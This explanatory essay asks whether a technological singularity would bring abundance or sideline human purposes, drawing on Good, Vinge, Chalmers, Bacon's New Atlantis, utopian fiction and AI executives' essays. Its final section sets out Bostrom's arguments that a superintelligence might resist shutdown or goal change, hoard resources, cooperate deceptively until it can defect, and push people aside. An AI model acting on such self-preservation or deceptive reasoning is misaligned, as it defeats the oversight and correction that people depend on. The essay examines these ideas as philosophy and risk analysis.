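# Would a technological singularity bring a golden age of plenty, or a world in which human ends no longer matter?

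## What the question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid jump in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, after which earlier ways of predicting events would fail. Some people who expect one think it would end poverty, disease and drudgery and bring a golden age, an old name for a time of plenty, peace and ease. Others think human purposes would no longer affect what happens. Both could be right, because a world could grow very rich while something other than people runs it, or while people live comfortably in it with nothing to do that anyone needs.

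### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964, printed in 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine, being a better designer too, could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

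That last condition, docility, matters because the explosion argument is about how much power machines could acquire, not whom the power would serve. Good was unsure how things would turn out. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant. Two years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had imagined medicine making giant strides every month while human scientists took "a back seat" and efficient robots put people out of work.

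The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that a critic can see which step to deny. Let AI mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers's premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, in each case unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He supports the move from AI to AI+ by pointing out that engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have one that works. (Biological reproduction, the present way of making human-level intelligence, does not improve so easily.)

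The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument. Suppose a gain of 10 per cent in one generation of machines yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains never stop, but they compound to only about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion.

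Chalmers calls superintelligence AI++. An AI that met a less demanding definition, outperforming the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, would be enough to raise all the questions about plenty and power. Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". If machine designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and then run on the faster computers, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but they leave room for machines far faster and more capable than people.

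Even if an intelligence explosion ran to completion, some abilities might lag behind. Chalmers notes that the ability to design machines may correlate well with the ability to do science, but much less well with wisdom or the capacity to be happy. Anyone who expects intelligence alone to bring a golden age has to explain why it would also bring wisdom and happiness.

### The failure of prediction

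Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, added the claim about prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought machines that ran such trials much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from lower animals. He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

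Vinge's own arguments suggest that his claim rules out only some forecasts. Taken literally, it would rule out all of them and end the inquiry, since nobody could say whether a singularity would bring plenty or ruin. But he went on to argue that people could not confine a machine that thought a million times faster than they did, and that competition between nations and firms would defeat any ban. Forecasts based on how people and their institutions have behaved would fail, because people would no longer be driving events. Conclusions based on physical limits, competition or logic are more likely to hold.

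### Plenty is not infinite wealth

Post-scarcity is a condition in which the goods people need, and most of what they want, can be produced with almost no human labour. Matter, energy and land would still be finite, and a fully automated factory would still need raw materials. Positional goods, such as high rank or the best site on a hill, would also stay scarce however much was produced, because their value depends on others having less of them.

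Keynes drew nearly the same line in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He called needs absolute if people feel them whatever their neighbours have, and relative if satisfying them means rising above the neighbours. He thought the relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", but that people could satisfy the absolute ones and then prefer to spend their energies on something else. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought this rise might be enough to solve the economic problem or bring the solution within sight.

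On Keynes's account, plenty is a threshold that an economy could cross through ordinary compound growth. A singularity would be a much faster way to cross it. A golden age doesn't strictly need a singularity either. Vinge guessed that if computer hardware stopped improving before any machine "woke up", people would probably see the result as a golden age and also as the end of progress.

### Three ways for human ends to stop mattering

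Human ends are the things people value and pursue for their own sake, alone or together, such as bringing up children, worshipping, winning a match or finding out how something works. These ends could still be worth having after a singularity even if they no longer affected how the world was run, just as a prisoner's wishes keep their moral weight when the guards ignore them. A singularity could change the role of human ends in running the world in three ways.

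*Loss of influence* means that whoever or whatever holds power no longer acts on human ends. Vinge reports a remark by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. The worry is older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing in 1951: "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

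*Redundancy* means that human ends are well served but human effort no longer contributes to them. Losing one's job to a machine is a mild form. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) calls the extreme form "post-instrumentality", in which even self-improvement no longer takes any effort from the person improved. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, picks out Bostrom's example of physical exercise, which nobody needs to do if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep.

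*Replacement* means that other minds, with other ends, take the place of humans. In Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, another response to Bostrom's book, a utopia with complete control over nature would mostly be home to "non-biological consciousnesses" and other new forms of life, and any humans who lived to see it would want to change too. Some people would welcome that. It can also be hard to say whether replacement has happened, because altered descendants of humans might keep many human ends.

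People's influence does not always match how much their work is needed. A retired couple with a good pension and a vote contribute little to production but still have a say, while an enslaved labourer is needed and has almost none. So even if machines make human work unnecessary, people will not necessarily lose control, and a promise that they will keep it does not address the worry that they will have nothing to do.

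### Four combinations

Plenty concerns how much human labour it takes to produce goods. Whether human ends matter, in the sense of having influence, concerns what guides decisions. Either can change without the other, which gives four possible worlds. Peter Frase's *Four futures* (2016) uses a similar grid, crossing abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy. His second division concerns which people hold power, but a singularity raises the further possibility that no people do.

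In Bostrom's "solved world", there is plenty, and people still direct it toward human ends. They develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth. The remaining puzzle is redundancy, because human effort is no longer needed.

The closing part of *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a world that has plenty but is not directed by human ends, and Vinge presents it as part of the best outcome he could ask for. Superhuman minds treat the people who chose to stay unaltered with kindness, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". These people would be comfortable but would not actually be in control. To those living in it, such a world might be hard to tell from Bostrom's.

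A world of scarcity in which human ends still matter is closest to the world as it has always been, at least where people govern themselves tolerably well. Frase calls his imagined version socialism. In e-flux's summary of his book, climate change and exhausted soils keep life hard, and people share burdens and advantages on terms they accept as equals.

A singularity could also bring scarcity in a world where human ends no longer matter. This possibility gets less attention, perhaps because people associate advanced machines with riches. Chalmers lists "an arms race of warring machines" among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Machines that used their output to fight one another could leave people poor as well as powerless. Good had a similar fear in 1962 and proposed a single machine controlled by the United Nations as the remedy.

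One of Frase's worlds, "rentism", does not fit neatly among these four. As the New Statesman describes it, the material conditions for luxury exist, but an elite has monopolised the technologies and patents. Human ends still shape that world, but only those of a few people. Everyone else loses influence much as they would if a machine had taken over, so it always matters whose ends a prediction is about.

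All four worlds are conceivable, but they may not be equally likely. The machines that would make goods cheap would also make workers and soldiers dispensable, so it seems quite possible that plenty would tend to come with a loss of human influence.

### How near, and what could count as evidence

Forecasts that name a date have a poor record in this field. In 1962 Good guessed that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1964 he had moved to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

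By December 2026, however, the subject was no longer remote. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. By the end of 2026, AI systems were also writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research behind their own successors, the step Good's argument depends on. They still did not meet his definition, which requires a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.

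Nobody has observed a singularity, so all the evidence about its aftermath is indirect. Utopian stories, from the Greek poet Hesiod through Francis Bacon to the AI companies, record what people have hoped for and which difficulties they passed over, but they cannot show that any of it will happen. Philosophical argument can establish what follows from its premises, though Chalmers claims only "a modicum of rigor" for his. Economic models also derive conclusions from assumptions, using numbers, so a model that assumes machines can replace all labour is not evidence that they will.

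Other evidence comes from observing cases that differ from the one in question. Rulers and employers have often come to need people less, but each time people still held the power. Researchers can study lottery winners, people who receive a guaranteed income, or champions beaten by a machine, though all of them live in a world where most work still needs doing. Researchers can also test how current AI systems treat human instructions, but they don't know whether far more capable systems would behave the same way. Surveys collect the opinions of experts and the public, none of whom have seen a singularity. Scenarios can show that a hoped-for institution would fail even under its own assumptions, but a consistent scenario may still be improbable.

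How far this carries over depends a good deal on the speed of the change. Vinge thought the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and said he had "only analogies to point to" for the period just afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind. Keynes expected abundance to arrive gradually, as larger and larger groups of people ceased to have economic worries. If Keynes was nearer the truth about the pace, people could watch the early stages and correct their expectations, whereas in an abrupt change they would have to rely on what they had worked out beforehand.

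## Utopian stories from Hesiod to the AI companies

People imagined lives of plenty long before anyone imagined a thinking machine, and their stories differ about where the plenty comes from and who controls it. Hesiod, a Greek farmer and poet of about 700 BC, placed it in the past. In *Works and Days* he describes a golden race of mortals who lived when the god Cronus ruled heaven. Crops grew without their labor, they feasted and never grew feeble, and they died as if falling asleep. Hesiod's own race, the race of iron, has no rest from toil and sorrow.

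Hesiod presents scarcity as a punishment. He writes that one day's work would keep a man for a year if Zeus, angry at a trick by Prometheus, had not hidden the means of life. Because the gods both gave and removed this plenty, the people who enjoyed it had no say in keeping it, and their successors cannot win it back. Hesiod can recommend only hard work and honest dealing to his brother, to whom he addresses the poem.

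Aristotle supplied a mechanical cause, though only as a hypothetical he knew to be false. In the first book of the *Politics* he supposes that every tool could do its own work on command, or could see what to do in advance, like the self-moving tripods that Homer gave to the god Hephaestus. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre unaided, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. The passage is part of a defence of slavery, although modern writers like to quote it as an early dream of liberation by machine. Aristotle's argument is that a household needs living tools because shuttles do not weave by themselves. He never considers what would become of slaves whose masters no longer needed them, and who might be freed or might be left unfed.

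### Bacon puts the golden age ahead

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and Lord Chancellor who died in 1626, thought that people could produce plenty themselves by finding out how nature works. Valiunas (2026), in *Francis Bacon's Tender Mercies*, quotes the opening prayer of *The Great Instauration*, Bacon's plan for renewing the sciences, which asks God to use him "to endow the human family with new mercies". Bacon also held that learning could advance only through collaboration and should be the work of institutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* notes. He thus moved the golden age from the past to the future and made human inquiry its cause. Thiel and Wolfe (2025), in *Voyages to the End of the World*, observe that Bacon placed the great miseries, ignorance and scarcity, in humanity's past.

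Bacon's most famous story, *New Atlantis*, fits this description less well than his programme does. Louise Liebeskind (2023), in *If Scientists Were Angels*, points out that he set it in roughly his own time, on an island whose institutions are already ancient. Stephen McKnight (2005), in *Francis Bacon's God*, finds a lost golden age in the story, an era of great seafaring civilisations whose wisdom people might recover. Bacon looks forward more clearly in the *New Organon*, where he wrote that it does not matter whether the ancients had already made the discoveries he hoped for.

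### Inside Salomon's House

In Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), European sailors on their way from Peru to China lose their way and reach Bensalem, an unknown island in the Pacific. Its people are Christian, prosperous and orderly. They nurse the sick sailors, and their officials refuse tips. The last part of the story is a speech by one of the Fathers of Salomon's House, the island's research college, who tells the narrator what the college is for and how it works.

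The Father says that the college exists to learn the causes and hidden motions of things, and to extend human power "to the effecting of all things possible". The only limit in that phrase is what nature allows. In stating this purpose, he does not say which of the possible things ought to happen.

Most of the college's resources go to food, health and long life. Its orchards bear fruit out of season, and its bakers and brewers make breads and drinks that some people live on without any other food. The fellows turn salt water into fresh in some pools. They adjust the air in "Chambers of Health" to treat particular diseases, and they have a "Water of Paradise" that prolongs life. They try poisons and surgery on animals to learn what might be done to the human body. They also make guns stronger than Europe's, boats that travel under water and a fire that nobody can put out.

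Thirty-six fellows do the research. Twelve Merchants of Light travel abroad under false nationalities and bring home books and reports of experiments. The rest work in threes. Depredators collect experiments from books, Mystery-men collect them from the crafts and liberal sciences, and Pioneers try new ones of their own. Compilers arrange the results in tables, and Dowry-men search them for practical uses and for causes. All the fellows then meet to discuss the findings. After that, the Lamps design deeper experiments, the Inoculators carry them out, and the Interpreters of Nature draw general principles from the results. Each round of findings guides the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but the process doesn't make the fellows more intelligent.

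The fellows also confer about which inventions to publish. They all swear an oath to conceal the rest, though they reveal some of these secrets to the state and keep others from it. When they tour the cities, they announce the new inventions they "think good", forecast plague, storms and scarcity, and advise people on how to prepare. Scarcity still threatens Bensalem, then, and the island has servants, merchants and salaried officials. Bacon never suggests that human labour will soon become unnecessary there. He imagined that better knowledge would bring abundance, but not that it would end scarcity.

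### Who sets the ends in Bensalem

King Solamona founded the college about 1,900 years before the sailors arrive. He thought the island was so happy that almost any change would make it worse, so he kept strangers out and forbade his subjects to travel abroad, except for the fellows on their missions. He settled the country's purpose, and his successors have mainly had to preserve it.

The living king appears only through a charter, which grants revenue and honours to a man with thirty living descendants over the age of three and calls the king his debtor. Bacon never shows the king choosing a policy or overseeing the college. Citizens decide a good deal within the family. At the feast that goes with the charter, the father settles quarrels, arranges help for relatives in distress and gives directions about marriages, and the city's governor enforces his orders if anyone disobeys. But Bacon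 mentions no assembly or election, and no way to petition Salomon's House. When the narrator's host, one of the Fathers of that House, arrives in the city, its people have not seen a Father for a dozen years. They are not told why he has come, and they line the street in better order than any army.

The narrator says the Father looked "as if he pitied men". This pity could come from the Christian charity that Bacon professed, or from the Father's belief that he is well above the people he is looking at. The citizens have no way of removing him, so they depend on his motive being charity.

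The college's handling of its secrets suggests how far its authority extends. A priest who runs the lodging house for strangers tells the sailors that the law forbids him to reveal certain things about the island. But the Father describes the college in full and lets the narrator publish the account abroad. The state may have approved this, but Bacon doesn't say so.

Bensalem's philosophers are all natural philosophers. The Interpreters of Nature work out general principles about how things behave, but no fellow is assigned to decide what is worth doing. Bacon had a theological reason for the omission. As Valiunas explains, he thought that the knowledge of nature Adam used to name the animals was innocent, and that the Fall came from wanting moral knowledge in order "to judge of good and evil" without God. On that view, research is blameless so long as religion supplies the ends, so the fellows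 pray every day for help in turning their work to good and holy uses.

But the college also vouches for the religion. Bensalem became Christian after a pillar of light appeared off the coast, and a fellow of Salomon's House declared the light a true miracle. Whether or not it was genuine, the people had to take the scientists' word for it. Grafton (2017), in *The Deceptions of Utopia*, notes that the college has "perspective-houses" for producing coloured lights and optical illusions, and wonders whether the fellows staged the miracle. Liebeskind calculates that the college was already some three centuries old, so it may have had the means, but she adds that Bacon gives the reader endless grounds for suspicion and no hard evidence.

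### Blueprint, warning, restoration or false salvation

Readers have never agreed on whether Bacon admired all this. William Rawley, the chaplain who published the work after Bacon's death, presented it as a model for a real college that would benefit mankind, and the founders of the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, read it similarly. Good evidence supports this reading. *On the Significance of the Literary Character of Francis Bacon's New Atlantis* (2010) cites a note of July 1608 in which Bacon planned a real research college, with galleries for inventors, rewards, provision for travel, and rules on publication and secrecy. He was therefore considering secrecy as a practical matter long before he wrote about it in a story.

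Rawley also reported that Bacon had meant to add a set of laws for the best kind of commonwealth, but preferred to get on with his natural history. Those laws might have explained who governs. In a passage quoted at VoegelinView, the political theorist Jerry Weinberger suggests that the picture is complete and only looks unfinished because Bacon was keeping part of his teaching hidden.

Weinberger is the best-known critic to find something sinister on the island. In *Science and Rule in Bacon's Utopia* (1976) he argued that, for Bacon, perfected science reverses the old moral ranking of moderation above excess. It might do so because much of the case for restraint is that the world cannot satisfy every desire, and a college that can do all things possible weakens that case. Liebeskind reports that Weinberger later called the Bensalemites "contented cows", and that another critic, Robert Faulkner,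 saw a single institution holding all religious, political and scientific power and handing out as much as it pleased. Liebeskind herself is gentler to Bacon. She reads the story as a fable about a people without lust, greed or war, who could perhaps be trusted with such a college, and she thinks every other society would be wise to hesitate.

McKnight rejects the idea that Bacon's piety was a disguise. Writers and artists at the court of James I portrayed the king as a new Solomon who would rebuild the Temple, and McKnight takes Salomon's House as the companion project. In his account, people first restore their relation to God and then recover their dominion over nature, whose benefits come only to the pious. The college would therefore serve ends it did not choose, provided that its fellows really were pious.

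Thiel, a technology investor, and Wolfe go furthest in the other direction. They think Bacon was secretly an atheist, that Bensalem offers a false salvation of peace and safety, and that Joabin, a Jewish merchant who befriends the narrator, is the Antichrist and the island's hidden ruler. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls their essay the second most popular article of 2025 in *First Things*, the religious magazine that ran it. Their case that Joabin secretly rules is thin. They argue that the college's work is so finely divided that no fellow could direct it, so somebody outside must. But the Father describes meetings of all the fellows, who could direct the college together. Thiel and Wolfe are right that Bacon leaves it unclear who runs the country.

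Bacon's sincerity matters less to the citizens than the arrangement he describes. They would depend on the college just as completely if it were pious as if it were not, and would be no better able to tell which it was.

### The comparison with AI laboratories

In the spring of 2026 the British politician Jesse Norman compared Salomon's House with the companies that build AI, in a Financial Times essay quoted at length in *Weekend reading links* (gulzar05, 2026). Norman calls AI "the industrialisation of Baconian induction" because it extracts patterns from huge amounts of data and uses them to predict and control. He worries that it lets people do more without necessarily understanding more, whereas the Father in Bacon's story puts the knowledge of causes first and power second. He also thinks the laboratories must decide, as Bacon's fellows did, what to release and what to hold back.

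Buijs (2026), in *Will AI systems remain beyond the law?*, makes the comparison job by job. Teams that gather training data correspond to the Merchants of Light, research scientists to the experimenters, and the groups that evaluate and align models to the interpreters. He thinks the college put itself beyond the law by deciding what to keep secret, and that AI companies could become powerful enough to do the same. His example is the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. He finds it well intended, but it is an internal document that no regulator controls. Buijs also recalls that Bacon himself did not escape the law, since Parliament impeached him for corruption and he was briefly imprisoned in the Tower of London.

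The comparison holds for secrecy but is weaker elsewhere. Salomon's House has no rivals or investors, so it could withhold a dangerous invention for centuries. If an AI company withholds something, a competitor may release it within months. This competition gives outsiders a little protection against a monopoly of knowledge, but it also pushes every company to release sooner than it might like. The college's inventions are also tools that do nothing until a fellow uses them, so Bacon had no reason to ask whether an invention might have goals of its own.

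### Four other answers to who decides

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes a king who rules the country below him from Laputa, a flying island. Thiel and Wolfe recount how the king can block the sun to bring famine and disease on people who refuse to pay their taxes, or threaten to drop the island on them. He hesitates to drop it because tall stone spires might break it. Swift's king is also restrained by his ministers, who own estates on the ground and will not help him enslave the country. The people below keep some influence because the people above still have something to lose there. A ruler who could get everything he wanted from machines would have less reason to hold back.

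In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine feeds, entertains and connects them. No one directs this society. A Central Committee announces changes, but Forster says it no more causes them than kings once caused wars. It gives way to pressures whose origin no one can identify. Each technician knows one part of the Machine and none understands the whole, so no one can mend it when it starts to fail. Humans lose their influence in the story without a tyrant or a hostile machine. Most of the characters are quite content until the end, so a survey of their satisfaction would not have revealed this loss.

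In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten World Controllers rule society and decide what everyone else will want. Hatcheries and nurseries condition each caste to like the work it will do. One Controller, a former physicist named Mustapha Mond, suppresses a biology paper because it might lead readers to think that life has some purpose beyond happiness. The fellows of Salomon's House also withhold findings, but Mond is more open about his reasons. His subjects get nearly everything they want, so in one sense the society serves their ends, but the Controllers chose those ends. A promise that AI will give people what they want has the same weakness if the AI can also shape their wants.

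The Culture, a spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels (1987–2012), is the happiest of the four. It has no money or compulsory work, and vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks wrote that any citizen may call a vote on any issue and that each citizen has one vote. But in his novel *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provokes a war without asking the citizens, so votes count in the Culture only as long as the Minds choose to respect them. Banks could make the Minds decent by writing them that way, but engineers would need another method to make real machines decent.

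### Two chief executives describe the future

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He took the title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about people freed from labour and watched over by machines, and he ended the essay by discussing one of Banks's Culture novels. He tries to be more careful than the genre usually is. He imagines millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel prize-winners in most relevant fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and lists what would slow them down: the time that experiments take, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human rules and physical law. Allowing for these, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That progress might defeat most infectious disease and cancer and double the human lifespan, which is very close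 to what the Father promised in Bensalem.

Amodei expects AI to favour health, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy and peace. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they join. On work, he accepts that people may eventually have little to contribute to the economy. One of several possibilities he floats is an economy in which AI systems give resources to humans according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. He says all of these ideas have many possible problems. This one would leave people with a good income but very little say over how resources were distributed.

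Amodei's earlier essay described a civilisation that had come safely through the arrival of powerful AI, and his later one, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about whether ours will. He discusses AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use them to kill on a large scale, governments that use them to seize power, and the loss of jobs. Unlike Bacon's Father, who expresses no such worry about Salomon's House, he includes AI companies among those who might seize power. He admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

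Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the take-off had already begun and that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He expects AI to speed up AI research, robots to build more robots, and data centres to help build other data centres, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. In his account, daily life changes less than one might expect, and people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs disappear, but he expects people to find new things to do, and remarks that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs fake.

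On the question of who decides, Altman proposes that researchers first learn to make AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and that companies then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting it become too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have great freedom within broad limits set by society, but he gives no procedure for setting those limits and asks only that the world start discussing them soon. The section on scenarios covers proposals that do describe institutions. Altman had sounded very different in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, leading figures in Silicon Valley were beginning to call publicly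 for a slowdown by October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a gentle singularity.

Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI and need a lot of money to build more. Forecasting plenty helps them attract investors and staff and keep the public patient. Forecasting danger can help too, since it implies that the product is powerful. Amodei acknowledged in the first essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits. The forecasts could still be right, and both men have seen more unreleased technology than their critics have. But given these incentives, the essays are poor evidence on points that outsiders cannot check, especially the claim that the benefits will be widely shared.

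The historian Jill Lepore, whom Hedges interviewed, makes the more serious charge that a small Silicon Valley elite wants to replace liberal democracy with automated systems, on the promise of "really endless abundance and no labor". She traces this outlook to science fiction and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. The charge does not fit these two essays very well, because Amodei spends many pages on how democracies might prevail and Altman wants society to set the limits. A fairer complaint is that, like Bacon, they describe the medicine and machinery in detail but only outline the politics.

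### Bacon on prophecies

Liebeskind relates that Bacon, in his essay "Of Prophecies", said people should despise prophecies as far as belief goes and keep them for winter talk by the fireside. One of Bacon's reasons was that people notice when a prophecy comes true and never notice when it fails.

Readers of Bacon's *New Atlantis* in 1627 had no way to tell which of its prophecies would come true. Thiel and Wolfe say that science went on to fulfil almost all of them, and the successes are impressive: submarines, flight, desalination, hearing aids, and glasses for seeing very small things. But the Father also claims to have some perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible, and says the fellows breed snakes and fish out of rotting matter.

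A forecast with families, lakes and cheap electricity in it is easier to picture than a bare claim that things will go well, but it must be less probable, because more things have to come true. Suppose that Altman's future needs AI systems to do what people want, ownership to stay dispersed and displaced workers to find something they like doing. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance, which is generous, the chance of all three is about 51 per cent. The choice of story can also mislead. Wang and Farrell (2026), in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, complain that the industry takes its vision of the future from the hopeful science fiction of the 1950s, while the present looks more like Dick's novels of deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious.

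A story is more useful for finding out what a plan has left out. Once a writer has to get characters through a day, somebody must repair the Machine or own the land under the flying island, and readers can see whether anyone has thought about it. A story can also give some idea of what living there would be like, which a growth rate cannot. Bacon foresaw many of the inventions but expected one college, sworn to secrecy, to produce them. He left out the thousands of rival laboratories, many of them commercial, that actually did.

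## Arguments about whose ends a superintelligence would serve

The inventions of Salomon's House have no goals, so the people who hold them decide what they are for. But a superintelligence may make long-term plans of its own. Those plans must aim at something, and that aim would matter at least as much as what its builders wanted. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt the common assumption that such an intelligent machine would have decent aims.

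### Why it need not share human ends

The standard argument comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defends two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which lead to a worrying conclusion once one adds some premises about power:

1. *Orthogonality.* An agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake.
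2. A superintelligence could therefore have a final goal that includes no concern for human beings.
3. *Instrumental convergence.* Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it survives, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
4. A superintelligence would see this, and could act on it even if people objected.
5. People use land and energy, and might try to switch the machine off or change its goal.
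6. So a superintelligence could have good reason to push people aside, even if it bore them no ill will.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Someone who is good at planning can plan a burglary as well as a rescue. Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions, such as very simple systems, which cannot hold complicated goals, and minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

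David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning more would not by itself give a machine better goals. Bostrom does not need Hume to be right, because even if beliefs can sometimes motivate, a strong enough desire could override them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, points out that this second argument requires goals that are both overwhelming and stable, as few human goals are, and that Bostrom supposes only that a programmer could create them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with an argument that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals are physically possible.

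The argument for instrumental convergence is based on what a machine needs to achieve any goal. A machine that wants only to calculate pi will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off, changes its goal or takes away its computers. It could recognize this without a survival instinct or greed. Bostrom compares avoiding such setbacks to filing a tax return, which people do without any drive to, because not filing would interfere with other things they want. A machine with a small goal might still act on a large scale. If its goal was to make 32 paperclips, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

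There are exceptions here too. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and one that arrived late might find its rivals had already taken everything worth having. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson's proposal looks more promising if many AI systems of similar strength arrive together, since they might want laws to protect them from one another, though they would still have to be willing to extend those laws to people.

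### Possible goals and likely goals

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a superintelligence could have alien goals. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not how easy it would be to build a machine with a particular goal. He does guess that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

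That guess looks much less plausible now. Engineers train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then reward the kinds of answer that people, or other models, rate highly, rather than writing a goal into it. This training would not accidentally produce a system that only calculates pi. The model learns a great deal about what people want and how they justify it, so it is hardly a random sample of possible minds.

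However, a system can know what people value without valuing it, as a con man does. Chalmers observed, before language models became important, that designers who use learning control only the starting point, the learning method and the rewards. They therefore do not set the final goals directly, and two systems with different goals might earn the same rewards during training. Bostrom warned that a machine could cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then stop once it could pursue that goal better without people. Evidence about how likely this is comes from tests of what current models value, which a later section describes, rather than from the orthogonality thesis.

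### Would a superior mind discover what is right?

Someone could accept these points about planning and still expect a mind far better than ours at physics and mathematics to be better at ethics too, so that it would find out what is really worth doing and do it. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would, in Chalmers's phrase, bring "a morality explosion along with it". Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

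This hope requires moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers have argued about whether such truths exist for more than two thousand years, and it would be rash to rely entirely on either side being right. The machine would also have to be able to discover these truths. AI systems have become very good at mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof. Nobody knows how to check an answer in ethics that way, so a more intelligent machine might only produce cleverer arguments for conflicting views. Moral realists can answer that people have made moral progress anyway, such as recognizing that slavery is wrong, and that a better mind could go further.

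The largest difficulty is motivation. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be superb at arranging his week so that all the agony fell on Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine could be a superb planner but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths or care about them. A Kantian might insist that such a machine would not be fully rational, but it could still be powerful enough to take over the world.

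Instrumental convergence, if right, creates a further obstacle. A machine that expected studying ethics to change its goal would have a reason, based on its current goal, to avoid studying ethics in depth.

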